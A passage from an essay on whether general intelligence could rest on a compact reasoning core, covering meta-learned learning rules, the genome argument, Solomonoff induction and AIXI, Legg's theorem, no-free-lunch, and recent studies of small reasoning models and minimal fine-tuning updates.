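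This is better evidence for a general core than the results on tables, because the agent had to gather its own data. AutumnBench also found that exploration was one of the main weaknesses of language models. But the new tasks came from the same simulated world as the training tasks, so the agent may have learned how to explore that world rather than how to explore in general.

An outer loop can also produce a rule for changing parameters. In reinforcement learning, people normally design the formula that determines how an agent learns from its rewards. *Disco RL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaces this formula with a neural network, the meta-network, which starts out random. Many agents play different games, all learning by the rule the meta-network defines. The outer loop measures how well they do and adjusts the meta-network so that future agents learn better.

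The researchers first developed a rule on 57 Atari games and used it to train agents on a collection of computer-generated games and a collection of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both collections to the outer loop to develop a new rule, which they tested on three further games, including Sokoban and NetHack. They report that their rules matched or beat the best human-designed ones on several benchmarks, and improved as the number and variety of environments in the outer loop increased. An earlier project, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had already transferred a rule from toy problems to Atari.

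Only the learning rule transferred in these experiments, so each agent still had to learn its game from scratch, as each DreamerV3 agent did. The rule also worked for agents with far more parameters than those used to develop it, so a rule of fixed size can produce learners of very different sizes. This is the clearest experimental case of a small learning rule producing a larger learner, though all the tests used games and simulations with a clear reward.

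### What is compact?

TabPFN has few parameters for such a widely useful model. The version that Hollmann and colleagues tested has about 7 million for classification and 11 million for regression, but the latest has 220 million. Some of those parameters may be unnecessary. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, TabPFN-3 scored within 0.003 of the full model's score on all eight medical datasets in a test that apparently used only half of its 24 layers.

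Much of the designers' knowledge is in the separate program that generates the artificial tables. This program contains no facts about medicine or metals, but it is built on the assumption that tables come from networks of causes linked by fairly simple functions. That assumption is useful in many fields, though it would not help with proving theorems.

### The genome and the cortex

The best-known argument that a small learning rule can produce a general reasoner comes from biology. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take 3.7 quadrillion bits, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore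 contain rules for building a brain instead of a wiring diagram.

Experience doesn't have to supply everything else, because a rule such as "connect cells of this type to nearby cells of that type" can set up millions of connections without any learning. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued that the genome's limited capacity forces evolution to find compressed wiring rules like this, and that they account for much of what animals can do. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and a spider doesn't have to learn to hunt. He also argues that this inherited structure is why animals learn so fast. If he is right, evolution would be the outer loop and a lifetime the inner one, and a newborn brain would be more like a trained TabPFN than a network with random parameters.

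Zador's reply doesn't show that the inherited part is large, since all of it must still fit in the genome. But the genome's limit of 750 megabytes is well above the 440 megabytes that TabPFN-3.5's parameters take up at 16 bits each. The genome argument therefore rules out a complete adult mind in the DNA, but leaves room for a great deal of specialized structure as well as a general learning rule.

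The case for a simpler rule depends more on how uniform the cortex is. In the 1970s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the cortex perform the same basic operation and differ mainly in what they connect to. Later experiments on newborn ferrets supported this. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part came to respond to visual patterns.

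Byrnes relies on this kind of evidence when he describes the cortex as a single learning algorithm. However, areas of the cortex differ in their layers and cell types, and the rewired ferrets had less orderly visual maps than normal ones. Mice also have a layered cortex but can't learn chemistry, so a uniform algorithm can't fully explain human generality. Size, language, culture and evolved training signals could each account for part of the difference.

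### Learning that lasts

People keep much of what they learn, and use it to learn more. In-context learning lasts only as long as the context. TabPFN is no better at its thousandth table than at its first, unless someone fine-tunes it. Language models in ordinary use have the same limitation, because developers usually fix their parameters before release. Saved notes, like those GPT-6 Astra used in new games, change what a model reads, but not what it can do without them.

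Notes and long contexts can help a lot, and a context can now hold much more than it could when Kirsch and colleagues described limited length as an obstacle. But the model has to find and reread the relevant notes every time, while a person who has practiced a skill for years no longer needs to look anything up. Developers have to train a model further to build new experience into its parameters, which can damage what it already knew. Agents trained with Oh and colleagues' rule do store what they learn in their parameters, but each one learns only in the environment where someone trains it.

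## Universal induction and the ideal agent

A learner with unlimited computing power could skip the training that meta-learning requires and instead consider every possible pattern, judging each one by the data. Ray Solomonoff described a predictor of this kind in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent, AIXI, that also chooses actions. Both definitions fit in a line or two and contain no facts about any subject. They are the strongest formal case for a compact core, if compact means having a short definition.

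### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million symbols that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

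K depends on the programming language or, more formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Shane Legg (2006) explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that any universal machine can imitate any other using a program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes K by at most a constant, however long the string is.

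Some short descriptions are more useful than others. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare Kepler, who compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations into three laws, with a stenographer who copies Brahe's catalog in shorthand. The shorthand is shorter than the original, but nobody could use it to predict where Mars will be next month.

### Solomonoff's predictor

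Solomonoff's method uses only programs that keep producing output beyond the data, as Kepler's laws do:

1. Take every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits.
3. Predict each possible next symbol in proportion to the total weight of the programs that print it next.

Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit:

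| Program | Length | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1 |

The shorter program has 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. If the next symbol is 1, the predictor discards the shorter program and relies on the longer one. This is Bayesian inference with a prior that favors short programs. The method also covers random sources, such as biased coins, if programs can output probabilities.

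The predictor learns remarkably fast. If K is the length of the shortest program that describes the true source, then

expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ K × ln 2 / 2

For a source of 100 bits, the limit is 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 35, over an infinite sequence. Each prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so there can be at most about 139 such errors on average. After that, the predictions must be close to the truth nearly all the time.

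The bound holds because the predictor gives the true source a weight of at least 2^−K, and so gives any data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true source gives them. Under the logarithmic loss used to train prior-fitted networks, the predictor's total loss therefore exceeds the true source's by at most K × ln 2, which is 69.3 when K is 100 bits. When there are two possible symbols, a prediction's expected extra loss is at least twice its squared error, so the expected total squared error is at most about 34.7.

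For a sequence with no randomness, a simpler argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol with more weight. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, which starts at no more than 1. The true program's weight of 2^−K is never eliminated, so there can be no more than K wrong guesses.

### AIXI

To choose actions as well, an agent has to know which results are better. The standard rule is to maximize expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

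EU(a) = Σ P(result | a) × U(result)

Suppose the robot reaching for a cup assigns utilities of 10 to success, 0 to no change and −20 to a spill. With the probabilities given earlier (0.7, 0.25 and 0.05), the expected utility of trying is 7 + 0 − 1 = 6. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, so the robot should try.

AIXI applies this rule with Solomonoff's weights in place of known probabilities. At each time step t it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. If m is the last step of its life, it chooses

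a_t = arg max(a_t) Σ(e_t) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_t + … + r_m] Σ(q) 2^−|q|

where the final sum includes every program q that outputs the percepts e₁ … e_m when it receives the actions a₁ … a_m.

| Part of the equation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Program q | Represents one possible world, which responds to the agent's actions |
| 2^−\|q\| | Gives worlds with shorter programs more weight |
| Sum over q | Adds up the worlds that fit the agent's history and one possible future |
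| r_t + … + r_m | Adds up the rewards in that future |
| Alternating max and Σ | Picks the best action at each later step and averages over the percepts that might follow it |
| arg max | Returns the action that begins the best plan |

The sum over programs is a universal world model. The terms to its left specify exhaustive planning, without the heuristics that practical planners use.

Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs fit its history. Under the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under the 12-bit program, the right button gives a reward of 5 and the left button gives nothing. AIXI gives an n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so the left button scores 1/1,024, or 4/4,096, and the right button scores 5/4,096. AIXI presses the right button, although the left one is four times as likely to give a reward.

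AIXI's equation has no separate terms for abstraction, self-monitoring or learning how to learn. It doesn't seem to need them, because short programs already capture what many cases share, and any program that makes a wrong prediction drops out of the sum. Perhaps a reasoner needs these abilities mainly because it can't consider every possibility.

### Why nobody can run it

With ten actions and ten possible percepts at each step, planning 20 steps ahead involves 10⁴⁰ possible futures. But even an enormous computer could not calculate AIXI's choices exactly, because the sum over programs is uncomputable. No general method can distinguish a slow program from one that will never print another symbol. A computer can keep raising its estimate of the sum by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to calculate how far the estimate is from the true value.

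Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, and approximating it doesn't fully solve this problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) recounts the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's argument that no computable approximation can have any of the predictor's optimality properties. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical review, traces the problem to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic. Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

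### Choosing the machine

The equation also depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. For prediction, a bad choice of machine adds only a finite amount of error, even over an infinite sequence. If one machine needs 1,000 extra bits to imitate another, the error limit for the 100-bit source rises from 35 to about 381, which is a lot for anyone with limited data.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no such protection. One of its constructions is a "dogmatic" prior. For any policy, such as staying in a corner of the kitchen, there is a machine that assigns 99% of the weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. The remaining 1% goes to the ordinary mixture of worlds.

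If rewards can range from 0 to 1, AIXI expects less than 0.01 on average from leaving the corner. If it expects 0.05 from staying, it stays. The two parts of the prior make identical predictions for an agent that stays, so nothing it sees can change their weights. It would have to leave the corner to find out that the kitchen is safe, and the prior makes leaving too risky.

Leike and Hutter show that a suitable prior can make AIXI perform almost exactly like any computable policy, including a terrible one. Another of their priors makes all actions look equally good to the agent throughout its life. The later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the Gödel prior, which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

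These machines are contrived; the dogmatic one, for instance, has a policy built into it. But nobody has found an agreed way to identify a natural machine, so part of AIXI's inductive bias lies outside its short equation, and the equation's length understates what someone would have to specify. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can reduce the problem, which fits the earlier evidence that world models depend heavily on how an agent gathers its data.

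### Legg's theorem

Legg asked whether a predictor could be nearly as general as Solomonoff's but still computable. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time, memory and data this takes. He proves that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more.

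The proof uses a predictor to build a sequence that defeats it. The first symbol is the opposite of the predictor's first guess, and each later symbol is the opposite of what it predicts after seeing all the earlier ones. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at first and then always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. This is one of the simplest sequences, yet the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

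A program for the new sequence needs only the predictor and an instruction to reverse its predictions, so it is barely longer than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor or simpler. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits, the sequence it fails on must be more complex than that, so the predictor must have a complexity of at least roughly 10,000 bits.

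Another of Legg's results greatly weakens this apparent case against a compact core, measured by program length. A single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates in fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol, at least from some point on. For the hundredth symbol, that allows about 10³⁰ steps. Sequences that require a complex predictor are so slow to compute that they could hardly matter in practice.

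After seeing n symbols, the short predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and uses the first one that fits. After 30 symbols, this takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ steps, or 146 years at a billion steps a second. Each further symbol multiplies the time by four. The predictor is compact and extremely general, but too slow to be useful. The parts of a practical reasoner that make it fast may be much longer than the part that makes it general.

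In Legg's construction, most of the extra length in a more powerful predictor encodes a single number, the count of programs up to a given length that produce output forever. The predictor needs this number to determine when to stop waiting for slow programs. The complexity his theorem requires is therefore not a store of facts about subjects such as chemistry or law.

Legg extends the theorem to reinforcement learners, since they have to predict rewards. He also proves that above a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no proof in a given formal system can establish that a predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. He concludes that developing such general predictors must become mainly experimental.

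### Approximations

In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a working approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW. It predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits instead of considering all programs. A method called context tree weighting averages over many ways of making this prediction, giving simpler ones more weight. To plan, the agent samples possible futures with a form of Monte Carlo tree search rather than searching exhaustively. The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man without being given the rules, although its Pac-Man play was far from optimal.

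Context tree weighting is fast because it covers a much narrower range of patterns. Legg describes it as powerful and general, but says it can learn only some complex sequences. For example, it would miss the pattern in the five cups, because their arrangement can depend on swaps from long before the recent bits the method uses.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) used universal Turing machines to generate data and trained neural networks to predict it. This extends the method behind prior-fitted networks to data generated by arbitrary programs. If the programs are chosen at random, with shorter ones more likely, a network with the lowest possible loss would make the same predictions as Solomonoff induction. They report that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data.

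"Universal" describes the source of the data better than the trained networks. Because some programs never finish, all of them have to be run with a cutoff, so the data lacks the patterns that take longest to compute. A transformer that answers immediately also can't carry out long serial computations, however varied its training is. CompressARC avoids this kind of pretraining, but it relies on an architecture built for colored grids.

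*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes an ideal learner for such data that starts with weights for many possible universal priors and adjusts them as it learns. In principle, this could make the choice of machine less important, though something still has to determine the initial weights. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it is uncomputable.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Solomonoff's predictor succeeds by preferring short programs. The no-free-lunch theorems show that some such preference is unavoidable. Suppose it has been sunny for five days, and two people predict the next two. One expects the sun to continue and the other expects rain on both days. There are four possible outcomes:

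| Actual weather | Correct days if predicting sun | Correct days if predicting rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, sun | 2 | 0 |
| Sun, rain | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, sun | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, rain | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, neither person has an advantage, whether there have been five sunny days or five thousand. The same holds for any two predictors. *Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, explains that each predictor does better than the other on exactly the same number of possible patterns.

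The theorem depends on treating all possible patterns as equally likely. Nearly all long sequences are about as complex as a series of coin tosses, so this assumption amounts to expecting a world with almost nothing to learn. Tor Lattimore and Hutter, and later Micah Goldblum and colleagues, have replied that the actual world is not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. *What are the no free lunch theorems* makes the same point about general AI, which has to perform well in only one, highly structured universe.

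This reply seems right, but it assumes that the world is simple enough for a preference for short programs to work, which the mathematics can't prove. *Solomonoff induction* questions whether Solomonoff's theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference, and concludes that no learning method is truly universal. Still, the theorems don't rule out an inductive bias broad enough for chemistry, contract law and chess, and a general reasoning core would need that breadth rather than success in every possible world.

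### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, a public argument broke out over whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence." According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he believes human intelligence is highly specialized and its generality is an illusion. His example is chess, which people play badly because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

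Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence." Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. By "general," he means that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also finds it remarkable that people invented chess and built 747s with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

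*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) defines universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and interprets Hassabis's general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. It argues that humans have neither, because even if the brain is roughly Turing-complete, its limited memory, time and attention allow it to handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The paper also argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, seems good at the game only because other people are worse.

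LeCun's side has the better argument about Turing machines, because a system that can compute something in theory may take far too long to do it. Turing-completeness was a poor threshold for generality for the same reason. Legg's short predictor, for example, can theoretically learn almost anything but needs 146 years to predict one symbol. Hassabis's point about 747s is much stronger than his point about Turing machines, because it concerns what people have achieved with the resources they have.

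Goldfeder and colleagues' use of the no-free-lunch theorem is less convincing. They argue that a system with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, because almost no energy would be left for each. This follows if each task has to be learned separately, but a general reasoning core would let a system use the same learning for many tasks.

The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, and to do what humans can't. They would judge a system by how quickly it adapts to new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. They call this specialization, but a system that met their goal would be general enough for Soares's argument, which depends on how far competence spreads beyond the training tasks.

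## How small reasoning can be made: separating it from knowledge

MYCIN's reasoning engine was easy to separate from its medical rules because people had written the two separately, but training a language model mixes reasoning and knowledge in the same parameters. Karpathy's proposed "cognitive core" would have a few billion parameters and give up encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for capability. It might not contain the date of a treaty, but it could look the date up and use it.

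The main objection to separating reasoning from knowledge is that reasoning may need background knowledge. People look up a fact only when they suspect it matters. A chemist who calculates a yield of 98 grams has no reason to check anything unless she already knows the reaction usually gives about 60. A small model with a search engine would have the same problem, so a cognitive core would have to keep some knowledge, though how much is unclear.

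### VibeThinker-3B

Researchers at the Chinese company Sina Weibo have tested how well a model of this size can reason. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe how they took an open programming model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further in four stages:

1. Imitation: stronger "teacher" models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the small model learned to reproduce them. It trained on the whole collection first, then only on hard problems with long solutions.
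2. Reinforcement learning: the model practiced mathematics, then programming, then science. Training gave the most weight to problems that it solved about half the time.
3. Self-distillation: the researchers collected correct solutions from each phase of the second stage and trained a single model on them.
4. Instructions: further reinforcement learning taught the model to follow users' requirements, such as a particular format.

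| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 (competition mathematics) | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

The model also made four attempts at each of 32 problems from LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, and 123 of the 128 submissions passed. The problems were new, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the solutions.

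Xu and colleagues explain this pattern with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Solving a problem with a checkable answer mostly takes searching, correcting errors and combining steps. The same procedures work on many problems, so they can fit into a "reasoning core" with few parameters. Knowledge needs coverage instead, because learning one fact rarely reduces the space needed to store another.

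Another result fits this hypothesis. The researchers had the model write 32 solutions to each problem, then pick out five key claims in each solution and check them. Solutions counted more toward the final answer when more of their claims passed. This removed about half of the remaining errors on AIME26 but only 9% of those on GPQA-Diamond, as we would expect if extra reasoning can't replace missing facts.

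### Other explanations for the gap

VibeThinker-3B's weak science score may come partly from its training, since size alone doesn't explain it. Qwen3.5-4B is barely larger but scores six points higher on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS-20B scores only 71.5 despite its 20 billion parameters. VibeThinker began as a programming model and was then trained on mathematics and programming before science.

The developer reported these results itself, and Xu and colleagues took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards where they could, so the testing conditions may differ. A more important limitation is that VibeThinker learned from larger teacher models. It shows that 3 billion parameters can hold a great deal of mathematical skill, but not that a model this small could have developed that skill without them.

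Competition mathematics also has its own body of knowledge, including theorems and standard tricks. At 16 bits each, VibeThinker's 3 billion parameters take up 6 gigabytes, eight times the capacity of the human genome, which leaves plenty of room for this knowledge. VibeThinker is small for a language model, but it is over 400 times the size of the Tiny Recursive Model, and nobody has shown how much of it is used for reasoning.

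### A 26-byte update

Another way to look for a small core is to find the smallest training update that makes a model reason well. Fine-tuning can change every parameter. A cheaper method called LoRA adds a correction to each of the model's tables of parameters, but even its smallest version trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

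W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

W is one of the model's existing tables, and W′ is the table after training. U, Σ and Vᵀ are derived from W and summarize its strongest patterns. Each P is a small table of random numbers that never changes. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which different parts of the model can share. These numbers control how strongly to add fixed mixtures of patterns that W already contains.

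Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 13 such numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 26 bytes. The paper reports two different improvements on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the text, the score rises from 76% to 91%. In the main table, it rises from 88.2% to 91.8%, and 76.0% is the starting score of a smaller model. The gain could therefore be 15 points or less than 4. Different testing conditions may explain some of the discrepancy, since the table's starting scores come from another study.

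The table's harder tests provide better evidence. On six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, the average score was:

| Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

So 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

An update this small cannot contain a method of reasoning. Its 208 bits select one of at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model, all determined by the original parameters and the random tables before training begins. The random tables contain no method for solving word problems, so the method must come from the original parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

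Models trained by imitation did worse than those trained by reinforcement learning, reaching only 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers. Morris and colleagues think this is because a model that imitates a written solution has to learn its wording as well as its method, whereas a reward only indicates whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Larger models needed smaller updates, which makes sense if they already contained more of what they needed. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems during pretraining.

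A short update also has little room to memorize the training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use this to limit how much worse a model can do on new problems of the same kind. Leaving out some smaller terms, the limit is

√( C × ln 2 / 2m )

where C is the length of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. With 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the limit is about 10 percentage points. If the update changed all 7.6 billion parameters, the limit would be far above 100 points and would guarantee nothing.

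Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a larger update by reinforcement learning, then trained a much smaller one to imitate the result. The smaller updates kept 84–97% of the accuracy. The general-knowledge questions covered subjects such as medicine and law, and the update was much too small to hold all the facts needed to answer them. Most of the improvement on these questions therefore probably came from better use of what the model already knew, although Zhu and colleagues describe the results as new capabilities.

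### Does reinforcement learning select abilities or add them?

To find out whether an ability is new, researchers compare models over many attempts, as Yuan and colleagues did with string functions. A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

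Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 99.4% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more reliable, but it can solve fewer problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several families of models. Base models overtook their trained versions when both had enough attempts, and Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained all the trained models' reasoning paths. (With so many attempts, some correct answers may be lucky guesses, so the reasoning behind them matters too.)

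*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) recorded which token a trained model would have preferred at each point in a base model's solution. The two models' choices differed on only 1–4% of tokens, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's top five. The paper's text reports no exceptions, but one of its tables gives exceptions of 0.01–0.12%.

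Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement made the base model match the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was guaranteed, because both models always chose their top-ranked token, so the replacements reproduced the trained model's text. The more informative results are that so few replacements were needed and that random ones did not help. But needing few replacements doesn't imply that the difference in ability is small. For example, a chess grandmaster's move is probably nearly always among a club player's top five candidates, yet the club player can't reliably pick it.

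Akgül and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence for selection. They took 50 mathematics problems that a base model solved only some of the time and collected 20 of its own attempts at each. They then trained a small update to favor the choices made in successful attempts over those made in failed ones, at points where the model was highly uncertain. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on six tests from 35.1% to 47.2% for about $5. One version trained by full reinforcement learning scored 41.0% at an estimated cost of $600, and another scored 48.5% at an estimated $6,300. The cheap method is close to a single round of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that rewards are unnecessary. But a model seems unlikely to learn much new mathematics from its own attempts at 50 problems.

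Reinforcement learning can add reasoning ability under other conditions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum because the standard method has nothing to reward when a model never solves a problem. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on single functions and then on combinations of them. The trained model's advantage grew with the number of attempts, which is hard to explain by selection alone.

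Reinforcement learning on problems that a model sometimes solves therefore seems mostly to make existing methods more reliable, as it did with backtracking. Training that moves gradually to harder problems can probably teach the model to combine those methods in new ways.

### Removing memorized text from a model

If reasoning and knowledge occupy different parts of a model, damage to one part might spare the other. In 2023, Tian Jin and colleagues found that making language models smaller, including by removing parameters, harmed their recall of facts well before it harmed their use of information in the input. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, removed parts of a model more precisely in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

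Merullo and colleagues use curvature, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its parameters change in a particular direction. Averaged across texts, curvature is high for directions the model uses for many texts. It is low for directions that matter only for a few memorized passages, because changing the parameters in those directions doesn't affect the model's errors on most other texts. The team removed low-curvature directions from three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

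| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Rare facts suffered most. The model still knew most countries' largest cities, but its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

The edit reduced performance on mathematics even more than on factual recall, although people usually think of mathematics as reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly calculated 80 and 160, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It could still plan the solution but had lost some of its ability to calculate. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model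 had either memorized arithmetic or used narrow, specialized directions for it.

This complicates Xu and colleagues' division between reasoning, which can be compressed, and knowledge, which needs coverage, because mathematics involves both planning and specialized calculation. A core could use a calculator for the calculation, much as Lee's models used a short program for the room swaps.

The separation was also imperfect. The edited model became worse at predicting ordinary text, and some of the reasoning it kept was weak to begin with. On a set of difficult computer science questions, for example, the model scored 26.1% before the edit and 26.3% after.

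### Unfamiliar programming languages

A model with a domain-independent core should be able to program in a new language once it has the manual. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* with two deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck programs use only eight commands to move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge program is a grid that the computer can move through in any direction. The models received the full rules and worked examples.

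In Brainfuck, OpenAI's o1 wrote correct programs to print two-letter words 64–71% of the time, while no other model exceeded 13%. Its programs to copy text were correct 95% of the time, but its programs to sort a list were correct only 1% of the time. Han and colleagues think o1's reinforcement learning probably helped. In Befunge, most models could print words given enough examples, but o1 never wrote a correct program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers, and the other models almost never did.

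Newer models also struggle with unusual programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and five unusual ones. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any of the unusual languages was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge when it could run its programs and correct them up to five times. Giving the models three worked examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

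Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap largely to unfamiliarity, since Python has over 300 times as many public code repositories as the most common of the five languages. But the languages are also difficult by design. Many Python programmers would fail to write a sorting program in Brainfuck on their first attempt, even with the manual open. A fairer test would use a language that is equally rare but easy to program in.

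The results still limit what we can infer from Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at planning problems with random names. Those problems renamed the actions but described them in a familiar way. Brainfuck changes the basic operations, so the model has to rebuild procedures it knows, such as sorting, from unfamiliar parts.

### Training on procedures without facts

Han and colleagues think models mix reasoning with knowledge because they learn to predict human text first and practice reasoning only afterwards. They propose starting with reinforcement learning, giving the model a separate memory for facts, and letting it read only a little text at a time so it learns fewer accidental patterns. In their experiment on a small Go board, a program trained by reinforcement learning from the start did better than one that first imitated expert games.

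Language is much harder to learn this way. A model choosing at random from 40,000 tokens has one chance in about 10⁴⁶ of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never receive a reward. If it had only ten tokens to choose from, the chance would be one in 10¹⁰. Han and colleagues therefore suggest starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols and gradually increasing the number of symbols. These tasks would contain no facts about the world, but the model could learn procedures from them that it later applies to language.

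Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had tried a related idea in 2021, using ordinary prediction instead of rewards. They trained transformers on meaningless strings of symbols that required three kinds of inference. In the first, the network gets a rule, such as XYX, and the values X = 3 and Y = 7, and has to work out the result, 373. In the other two, it has to recover the values from the rule and the result, or the rule from the values and the result. Networks that started with these exercises later did better at mathematical tasks such as proving theorems. They still had to learn mathematics from mathematical data, so the exercises only gave them a better starting point.

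## Does reasoning learned in one domain carry over to others?

Wu and colleagues' networks got better at mathematics after training on meaningless symbols. If one core does the reasoning in every subject, such results should be common, because improving the core should help wherever a model uses it. A model should also use the same internal parts to reason about every subject, and models that do well on one kind of reasoning test should do well on others.

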